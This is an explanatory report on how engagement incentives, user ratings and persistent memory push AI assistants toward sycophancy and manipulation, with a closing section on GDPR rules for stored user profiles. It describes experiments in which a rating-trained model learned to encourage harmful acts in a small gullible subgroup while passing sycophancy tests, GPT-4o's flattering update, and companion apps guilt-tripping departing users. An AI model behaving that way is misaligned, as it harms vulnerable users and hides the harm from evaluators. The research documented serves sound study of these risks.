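In another scenario, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few gave higher ratings to encouragement. The text introducing each user hinted at whether that person was independent or gullible. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest ratings overall because each group got the answer it preferred.

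A persistent user model could contain the same kind of hint, such as a note that the user usually does what the assistant suggests. The problem would not show up in averages. The original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but talked more users out of their trips. Adding safety examples improved its test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice.

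Williams and colleagues designed some users to reward harm, so their results show what training on ratings can produce, not how often it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later found part of the pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

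Some people, for instance, had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. A few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appears can't reflect that regret. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to hand over such decisions, which would make the ratings less misleading. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

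Training for a seemingly harmless goal can also produce flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained for warmth became more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it drives engagement. None of these later studies shows a commercial assistant singling out gullible users, as the model in the 2024 experiments did.

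### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at a large company is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an investigation into ChatGPT's effects on users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 OpenAI had come to treat the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure.

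For the update, OpenAI had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial on its own. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A handful of candidate versions went into A/B tests, and one known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. HH also did well in automated evaluations. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tested it by hand and thought it was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

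OpenAI had told its models to avoid sycophancy, but none of its release checks measured it, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the impressions of a few experts against good metrics. It relied on the metrics and completed the release on Friday, April 25.

Users noticed the change immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the update also led ChatGPT to fuel anger, reinforce negative emotions and urge people to act impulsively. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

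Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the late-March version OpenAI had just brought back was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than older versions. Users' complaints had led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery within days, but a milder form remained. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

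The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway, or how many crises resulted from these updates.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later, on May 2, the company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would block a model over it even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's measures of success favored flattery, and its managers trusted those measures over employees who had noticed the problem. Nothing in either account or in the Times's reporting suggests that the company set out to make a model that flattered users.

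### What OpenAI said it optimizes for, and its growth targets

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

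In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This target doesn't contradict the August statement, which openly included return visits. But people can also come back out of habit. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out that people's repeated choices may partly reflect the effects of earlier exposure. They present such feedback loops in chatbots as a hypothesis to investigate, not a proven effect.

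*ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, The Decoder's summary of an article The Information published before ChatGPT had ads, reports that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had worked at Meta. They included Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. Current and former employees said that many of OpenAI's projects resembled Meta's aggressive growth tactics, and an internal survey included a question about whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta".

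A company that suddenly has hundreds of millions of users will naturally hire people who have run products of that size, so the number of such hires alone proves little. The more serious claim is that OpenAI was prioritizing engagement metrics when it tuned its models, although research was supposed to be separate from the rest of the company. The aim was reportedly to get people to log in daily instead of weekly or monthly. This claim is second-hand, but it fits the Times's account of daily return rates and the October target.

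OpenAI says it seeks "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it looks at return visits because they show the product is useful enough to come back to.

### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, so they have more reason than most assistants to make leaving feel rude. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each app and sorted the replies by hand.

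PolyBuzz used emotional manipulation in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The researchers' average of 37.4% covers only these five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used emotional manipulation, so the practice is avoidable. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

The cause of this pattern is less clear. Chai had ads and scored lowest of the five, while Replika had none and scored higher, so ads alone don't explain the differences. Character.ai and some of the other apps also offer user-created characters, so a possessive line may come from the personality a user wrote. The company still decides which characters to show and whether to stop such lines.

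To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person then got one of six replies and could leave or continue. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to stop using the app |
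|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Replies that hinted at one more thing made people curious enough to stay, while pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back. Many people were just being polite. They weren't staying for enjoyment, and in a sample of those who continued, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

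The most effective reply, a hint at something unsaid, was also one of the safest for the company. People who read it were no more likely than the control group to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. Competition may therefore discourage companies from making a chatbot beg, but it gives them little reason to avoid such hints. The experiments measured a minute or so of extra chat with an unfamiliar bot and what people said they would do about an imaginary app. They don't show whether such replies keep real customers for months.

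### Teasers, streaks and break reminders

General-purpose assistants use a milder version of the same hint. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, May 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a follow-up question or a suggested next step. ChatGPT has also used teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". The Information reported that OpenAI employees objected to such "engagement farming".

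A suggested next step can be helpful. An assistant that works out the woman's loan and then offers to compare three lenders saves her from having to think of the comparison herself. A teaser is harder to defend, because the assistant could have included anything useful about her loan in the answer.

Dark patterns are designs that mislead people or push them to act against their own interests. Joshi and colleagues found 37 in earlier research on websites, games and other technology that could apply to chatbots. One is Replika's use of streaks, which reward people for logging in every day for a week. The report gives examples of the patterns but doesn't measure how common each one is, so it doesn't support Luria's comment in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* that dark patterns shape interactions with "all the major AI chatbot interfaces."

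The catalog also includes adapting persuasion to an individual's personality and approaching people when they are vulnerable. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were using vulnerable moments. Muse's sample note about nudging a user after 10 PM became public five months later. It is closer to such evidence, but it concerns when a person responds best, not when she is most vulnerable.

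Even a feature meant to limit use can push people to continue. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a pop-up that appears during long sessions and asks whether it is a good time for a break. The report criticizes its two buttons. "Keep chatting" stands out in black, while the other option, "This was helpful," is plain text and doesn't indicate that it ends the session. A button labeled "Stop for now" would have been clearer.

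### How far the safeguards can be checked

Anyone who chats long enough can see OpenAI's break reminder, and Joshi and colleagues still described it in May 2026, so it seems to have survived the October growth push. But outsiders can't tell whether it works unless OpenAI publishes how many people stop chatting when it appears, compared with similar users who don't get one. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting when reminders appear, so it could make them rarer without removing them. Anthropic's quiet hours leave more of the decision to the user, but only help people who turn them on.

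Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by when a company says it measures finished tasks. A user might end a chat about a car loan because she has her answer or because she has given up, and the company has to guess which. OpenAI has promised to measure usefulness over the long term. To check such a promise, an auditor would have to see how much weight the company gives to finished tasks, ratings and daily visits when it trains a model and when it chooses between two versions.

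Companies have published some unflattering findings on over-reliance. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analyzed millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users, and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. The Times reports that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

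OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had in autumn 2025. Outsiders can't reproduce the figure, because it depends on private conversations and on how OpenAI distinguishes attachment from ordinary fondness. The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues has a similar limitation, though its finding about thumbs-up ratings is evidence against relying on a signal that AI companies commonly use.

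Computing costs are another possible restraint, especially on long sessions, because the model normally reprocesses earlier messages with each new one. If all exchanges are equally long, a chat of 10 exchanges means processing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 exchanges' worth of text. A chat of 40 means processing 820, about 15 times as much. Companies can reuse earlier calculations or shorten the history, so the real cost rises less steeply. They don't publish what a session costs them.

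Four separate chats of 10 exchanges would require processing only 220 exchanges' worth of text. Computing costs therefore give a company a reason to avoid very long sessions, but much less reason to discourage someone from opening the app four times a day. A target for daily users also rewards those visits.

A released model's behavior is easier to check than a company's internal goals. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 and found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that the model had improved but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

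OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure over this change. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that some users found GPT-5 cold and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, OpenAI also promised users a choice of friendlier personalities. This choice can serve people's reflective interests if they know what they are getting, but someone who picks "friendly" may not expect less accurate advice.

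In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, despite protests from users attached to the model. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. OpenAI was willing to disappoint them, but because the group was so small, the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if a less flattering model drove away 5% of its daily users.

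## Does knowing the user make an assistant more persuasive or more flattering?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering to users in general. An assistant with a persistent user model could tailor its flattery and its arguments to one person. It might know that the woman with the car loan is proud of being careful with money, or that she gives in when someone mentions her son. Researchers have tested whether such knowledge makes AI more persuasive, though mostly on political opinions.

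### Persuasion and manipulation

An assistant persuades the woman openly if it gives her reasons she can check and reject, such as that a seven-year loan costs more interest than a four-year one. It manipulates her if it exploits a weakness or hides its purpose, even if everything it says about the loan is true. For example, it might save its suggestion for an evening when she is exhausted, or recommend a lender without saying that the lender paid for the recommendation.

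How persuasive AI is and how much more persuasive personal information makes it are separate questions. If personal information adds a lot, the stored profile is itself a danger, and deleting it protects the user. If it adds little, the user is about as easy to persuade with memory switched off, and what the company has told or trained the assistant to argue for matters more.

### How persuasive AI is with strangers

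AI can now persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with AI models or human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group chatted about a non-political topic. Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 13.

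The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes gets reasons but can't realistically check them.

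In another experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers from a British firm. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading protects people less when they make a single decision that commits them for years, such as taking out a car loan.

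*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. In the contest with the debaters and fundraisers, the persuaders and listeners were strangers, so AI evidently doesn't need a long record of someone to change their mind.

### What personal details add

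The best-known evidence that personal details make an AI more persuasive comes from an experiment with 900 people in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated a political or social question for ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would come to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human without the facts. Human opponents who received the facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

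But this comparison changes two things at once, because it sets an AI with personal details against a human without them. To find out what the details add, the researchers had to compare GPT-4 with and without them. They first reported a statistically significant difference because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) put the increase in the odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The study alone can't show whether personal details helped a great deal or not at all.

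A much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured the difference more precisely in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. To personalize the AI's arguments, the researchers gave the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, trained it on conversations that included personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

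Other changes affected persuasion more. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Personalization can even make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, a question on which they had no prior opinion. Experts recommended setting the money aside, and an AI assistant argued against it. For some participants, the assistant said it would base its explanations on their job or hobbies, then used matching analogies. The most persuasive version was a plain assistant that was neither personalized nor made to sound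 warm. With every version, most people who had first followed the experts changed their decision after talking to the AI.

Tailoring a message with wrong personal details seems to make it less persuasive than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a pair of studies on written appeals for donations, reports that appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than general ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than general ones in one study but not in the other. A company whose assistant relies on an outdated or mistaken memory of a user may therefore lose some of its influence.

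*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the closest test of memory itself. In it, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. Participants noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the AI, find it more useful or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

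The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the group with memory. That group also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Both personalized groups were less inclined to follow advice after the first day. The version with memory had no memories to use by then, so its instructions on how to personalize answers may be a better explanation than memory.

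### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. The wide interval in the debate experiment is compatible with the small average effect in the larger project. Personalization generally looks stronger when a study lacks the right comparison group. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization seemed to be the most effective strategy. When a fourth experiment added a group without personalization, there was no significant difference.

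Studies also use different information about people. Someone's reasons for opposing school uniforms affect how she thinks about them, but her age may not. Psychologists Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that personality and moral values should matter more than demographics. In a 2024 study summarized by Akbulut and colleagues, Matz and others found that ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. These messages also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

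Conversation may reduce the advantage of having a stored profile, because people tell the AI what they think as they talk. If a user objects that she can't afford $500 a month, the AI can respond to that without having stored anything about her.

The evidence is still thin. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

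### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, people discussed an assigned topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant tries to influence people during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After a month of getting used to it, 3,160 people continued for eight weeks in randomly assigned groups.

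One group used a chatbot that argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used a normal chatbot throughout. A third group used a normal chatbot until the end, when they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure that combined three questions, covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

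Covert persuasion worked poorly partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot brought it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift more.

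Hiding the purpose also made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the study.

This is reassuring about politics but less so about shopping. Only 1.8% of conversations on the platform were about economic problems, so the chatbot had few chances to mention basic income. A company that wants to sell car loans has a chance when the woman asks about a car loan.

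A smaller test in the same project is closer to her situation. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a favorable one. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.10 remained after three weeks. A hidden slant can therefore be reasonably persuasive when the user is already discussing the subject.

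The project can't show what effect a user model has. Participants who already used an AI could import a description of themselves from their old assistant, but the researchers did not vary whether the chatbot had that description.

### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments used a profile built over months. Five days of summaries contain much less than a year of chats, emails and purchases. A long record might reveal which arguments a person has accepted before, but it would also contain more outdated information.

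The experiments also tested personalization mainly as a way of wording an argument, but a company with a user model can also choose what to offer and when. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant suggests an expensive loan to 1,000 people at random times and 10 accept. If it instead makes the same suggestion on an evening when each person is three times as likely to say yes, 30 accept. The studies didn't measure the value of a note like Muse's about late-evening nudges.

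Persuasion about purchases has received less attention than persuasion about political opinions. Many people have thought about immigration for years but have never compared car loans, so they may resist persuasion about loans less, as participants did in the flood-barrier experiment. But buyers risk their own money, which could make them more careful than people answering a survey.

The participants were also mostly paid volunteers, and no experiment singled out people who were desperate for money or in a mental health crisis. An average effect close to zero could hide a large effect in a small group, as it did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where a model learned to target 2% of users. Researchers can't ethically try to sell bad loans to people in a crisis, so evidence about them will probably have to come from companies' records.

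Slow changes are also hard to study because, as Li and colleagues point out, a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment leaves no record that anyone can copy and inspect, unlike a dangerous answer.

### Memories that invite agreement

There is stronger evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases, each consisting of about ten memories about an invented user followed by a question.

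In 200 cases, the right answer didn't depend on what the user believed, but a memory gave the model a chance to agree with her. For example, a user whose stored memories say she considers leasing a waste of money might ask for a neutral comparison of leasing and buying. Another 200 cases tested whether the model would use a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life. The worst combination was memories about education in answers about health. In the remaining 100 cases, the model needed a memory to answer well.

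Another AI model graded the answers. For the first two kinds of case, each model answered three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure.

| Model | Sycophantic answers | Misplaced memories | Failure to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
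| Grok 4 | 100% | 86% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These rates don't measure how often assistants fail in daily use, because the researchers used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. They kept the combinations that also caused failures in models not used in the search. As in CIMemories, a case counts as a failure if any of several attempts produces a bad answer, which raises the rates further.

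But the memories did cause much of the problem. When the researchers removed them, sycophancy fell substantially. When they replaced the memories with those of other invented users, misplaced memories became 2 to 12 times rarer. The differences between models also show that a company can reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 rarely used a memory in the wrong place, although it also missed helpful memories more often than Claude or Gemini did.

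In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information from these chats, and counted how often a model failed to say that the person asking had done anything wrong. A memory profile of the student increased such answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

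Llama became more agreeable when given the full conversations, and even when given artificial ones unrelated to the user. So some of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the context window, regardless of what the model learns from it. In a separate test with political explanations, models reflected a student's views more only if they had inferred those views correctly.

### How a corrected mistake becomes a memory

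Part of the problem is what memory software stores. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief to an AI. They passed these to Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three memory systems that developers can add to their products. Then they asked a model a question to which the user's belief suggested the wrong answer, and counted how often the belief made the model abandon a correct answer.

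When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched to the user's answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it had only the stored memories, the rate was 18% with Zep, 34% with MemOS and 41% with Mem0. The increase was much smaller for science and medicine, from about 1% to at most 4%.

The researchers traced this mainly to the step that extracts memories from a conversation, which tends to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's reply. Suppose the woman says in March that a longer loan is cheaper because the monthly payments are lower, and the assistant explains that she would pay more interest overall. The software stores "User prefers long loans because they are cheaper," so in October the assistant has a record of her mistake but not of its correction.

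If the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the problem nearly disappeared. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. But people often read a correction and move on without acknowledging it. Including the AI's replies in what the software extracts, or storing a summary of the conversation, also reduced sycophancy. The experiment did not cover the memory systems inside ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which may store corrections better.

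Users can also be wrong about what they said before. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a user refers to a memory that doesn't exist, to test whether the assistant goes along with it.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

An AI that agrees with people can change how they see others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, most of them discussed a personal matter with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group used no AI.

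By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

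The AI in this study kept no memory between conversations, yet people felt increasingly understood by it. Memory might strengthen that feeling, though the five-day experiment at Google DeepMind didn't find that it increased closeness. In another trial that Akbulut and colleagues cite, access to past chats didn't make an AI more appealing, but people saw it more as a friend than as a tool.

Flattery can make persuasion easier. People who used an agreeable AI felt more inclined to follow its advice. If an assistant has spent three weeks telling a user that she is good with money, she may be less likely to question a loan it recommends.

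### When memory improves advice

Accurate memories can correct a model as well as mislead it. When the invented user in the experiment by Bensal and colleagues was right and the model had initially been wrong, stored memories still led it to agree with the user, and so to answer correctly, on 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the science questions.

An assistant has better reason to trust the user on facts about her own life, because only she knows about her son's nut allergy or how safe her job feels. In the PersistBench cases that required a memory, most leading models could use such facts, and an assistant that ignored them would give worse advice. Still, people in the Google DeepMind experiment didn't find advice more useful when the AI remembered them. Five days may have been too short, or the AI may have learned most of what it needed in each conversation.

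It is hard to remove the harmful influence of memories while keeping the helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only memories similar in meaning to the question. The strictest filter reduced sycophantic failures from 88% to 14% and eliminated misplaced memories, but it also raised the rate at which models failed to make full use of a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

The model struck a better balance when instructed to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. These instructions would suit the woman better than a strict filter, which would probably have removed the memory of her fear for her department.

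## What does data protection law require?

Suppose the woman with the car loan lives in Lyon, and her assistant has stored this sentence about her: "Fears failure in career decisions; mentioned taking antidepressants." She didn't ask it to remember either fact. She brought up the antidepressants to ask whether she could drink wine at a wedding.

The main law on the records that AI assistants keep about users is the GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. American companies have to follow it too when they offer services to people in the EU.

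### One memory under the GDPR

The sentence is personal data, including the first half, which is a judgment about her, because it relates to someone the company can identify from her account. In 2017, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that an examiner's comments on the exam paper of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, were Nowak's personal data. The same reasoning covers an assistant's assessment of its user.

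The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her health, finances, interests or behavior. An assistant profiles a user when it concludes from several chats that she fears failure, or when it uses a record that she takes antidepressants to estimate whether she will click on a loan ad. Recording that she takes antidepressants is not profiling by itself. Profiling is legal if the company tells her about it and has a legal basis.

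When a user mentions her antidepressants while asking about wine, she reveals something about her health, which makes this special category data. Companies may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and for an assistant the only realistic one is usually explicit consent. Her question shows that she wanted an answer, but she didn't expressly agree to a lasting record. A message asking "Should I remember that you take antidepressants?" would settle whether she consents. A general switch for memory is weaker evidence of consent, unless the text beside it mentions health. Many of the health entries that researchers found in ChatGPT's memory were saved without a request from the user, so European users could argue that the company should never have stored them, though this argument is largely untested.

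A company needs only an ordinary legal basis to store the fact that a user fears failure. Three of the six in the GDPR could apply: the user's consent, a contract that the company can't fulfill without the data, or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the user's own interests don't override. It is hard to argue that ChatGPT's contract with its users requires memory, because ChatGPT also works with memory switched off, though a company might argue that remembering people is part of a personal assistant's purpose.

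The company must also decide in advance what it is storing the data for, and it may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Choosing an ad is a different purpose from remembering the tablets so that the assistant can warn her about alcohol. To use the data for ads without new consent, the company would have to show that the two purposes are compatible, considering how closely they are related, how sensitive the data is and how the change could affect her. It would struggle to show this for data about antidepressants.

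### Seeing, correcting and deleting the entry

A user can ask the company for a copy of their data, and the company normally has a month to answer. This right covers the company's conclusions about them as well as what they typed, so it is broader than the right to move data to a rival. A memory summary that leaves out details would not be a complete answer, although the company may withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people.

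A user can also have mistakes corrected. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. If the memory system concludes that the user can now eat gluten, the company has a problem under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A judgment such as "fears failure" is harder to prove wrong than a claim about an allergy. In Nowak, the court said that accuracy depends on the data's purpose. An exam is supposed to record the candidate's mistakes, but a memory is supposed to describe the user as she is, so she has a good case for correcting a description that doesn't fit.

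A user can demand that a company delete a stored entry about her if she withdraws the consent the company relied on, if the company no longer needs the entry, or if it had no right to store it. The company may keep what it needs for a legal claim. Deleting a line from a database is technically simple, though tests have found that assistants don't always succeed. Deletion is much harder if the company has also trained a model on the entry. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator says that correcting or erasing such data "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting the model altogether.

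The right to object to direct marketing is the strongest of these rights, because the company can't weigh its own interests against hers. Once she objects, it must stop using her data for marketing, including any profiling it does for that purpose. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta under the same rule in UK law, arguing that ads on a website count as direct marketing. The UK regulator agreed, but no court decided the question, because Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data to target ads at her. Even if the woman objected, an assistant could still show her an ad about the topic of her current question.

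Small companies can be fined for ignoring requests to delete personal data. *Italy's Garante fines Barbuti €5,000 for texts sent after erasure request* (Rijo, 2026) describes a customer who asked the Italian company Barbuti to delete their data in June 2024. The customer emailed the company's online shop, got no reply, and kept receiving advertising texts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the company even though the request had gone to the wrong inbox.

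### Why the rule on automated decisions rarely applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, as when a bank's software rejects a loan application. Companies may still automate such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with the person requires it, or if a law allows it. Even with consent or a contract, the person can ask for a human to review the decision.

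An assistant's advice to the woman to borrow less isn't a decision, because she can ignore it. Choosing which ad to show her is a decision, but not usually a significant one. European data protection authorities described an exception in guidelines they completed in 2018. If a company knows that someone is in financial difficulty and regularly shows her ads for high-interest loans, she may take one and get deeper into debt. That effect could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The effect of one ad for a car loan probably wouldn't be.

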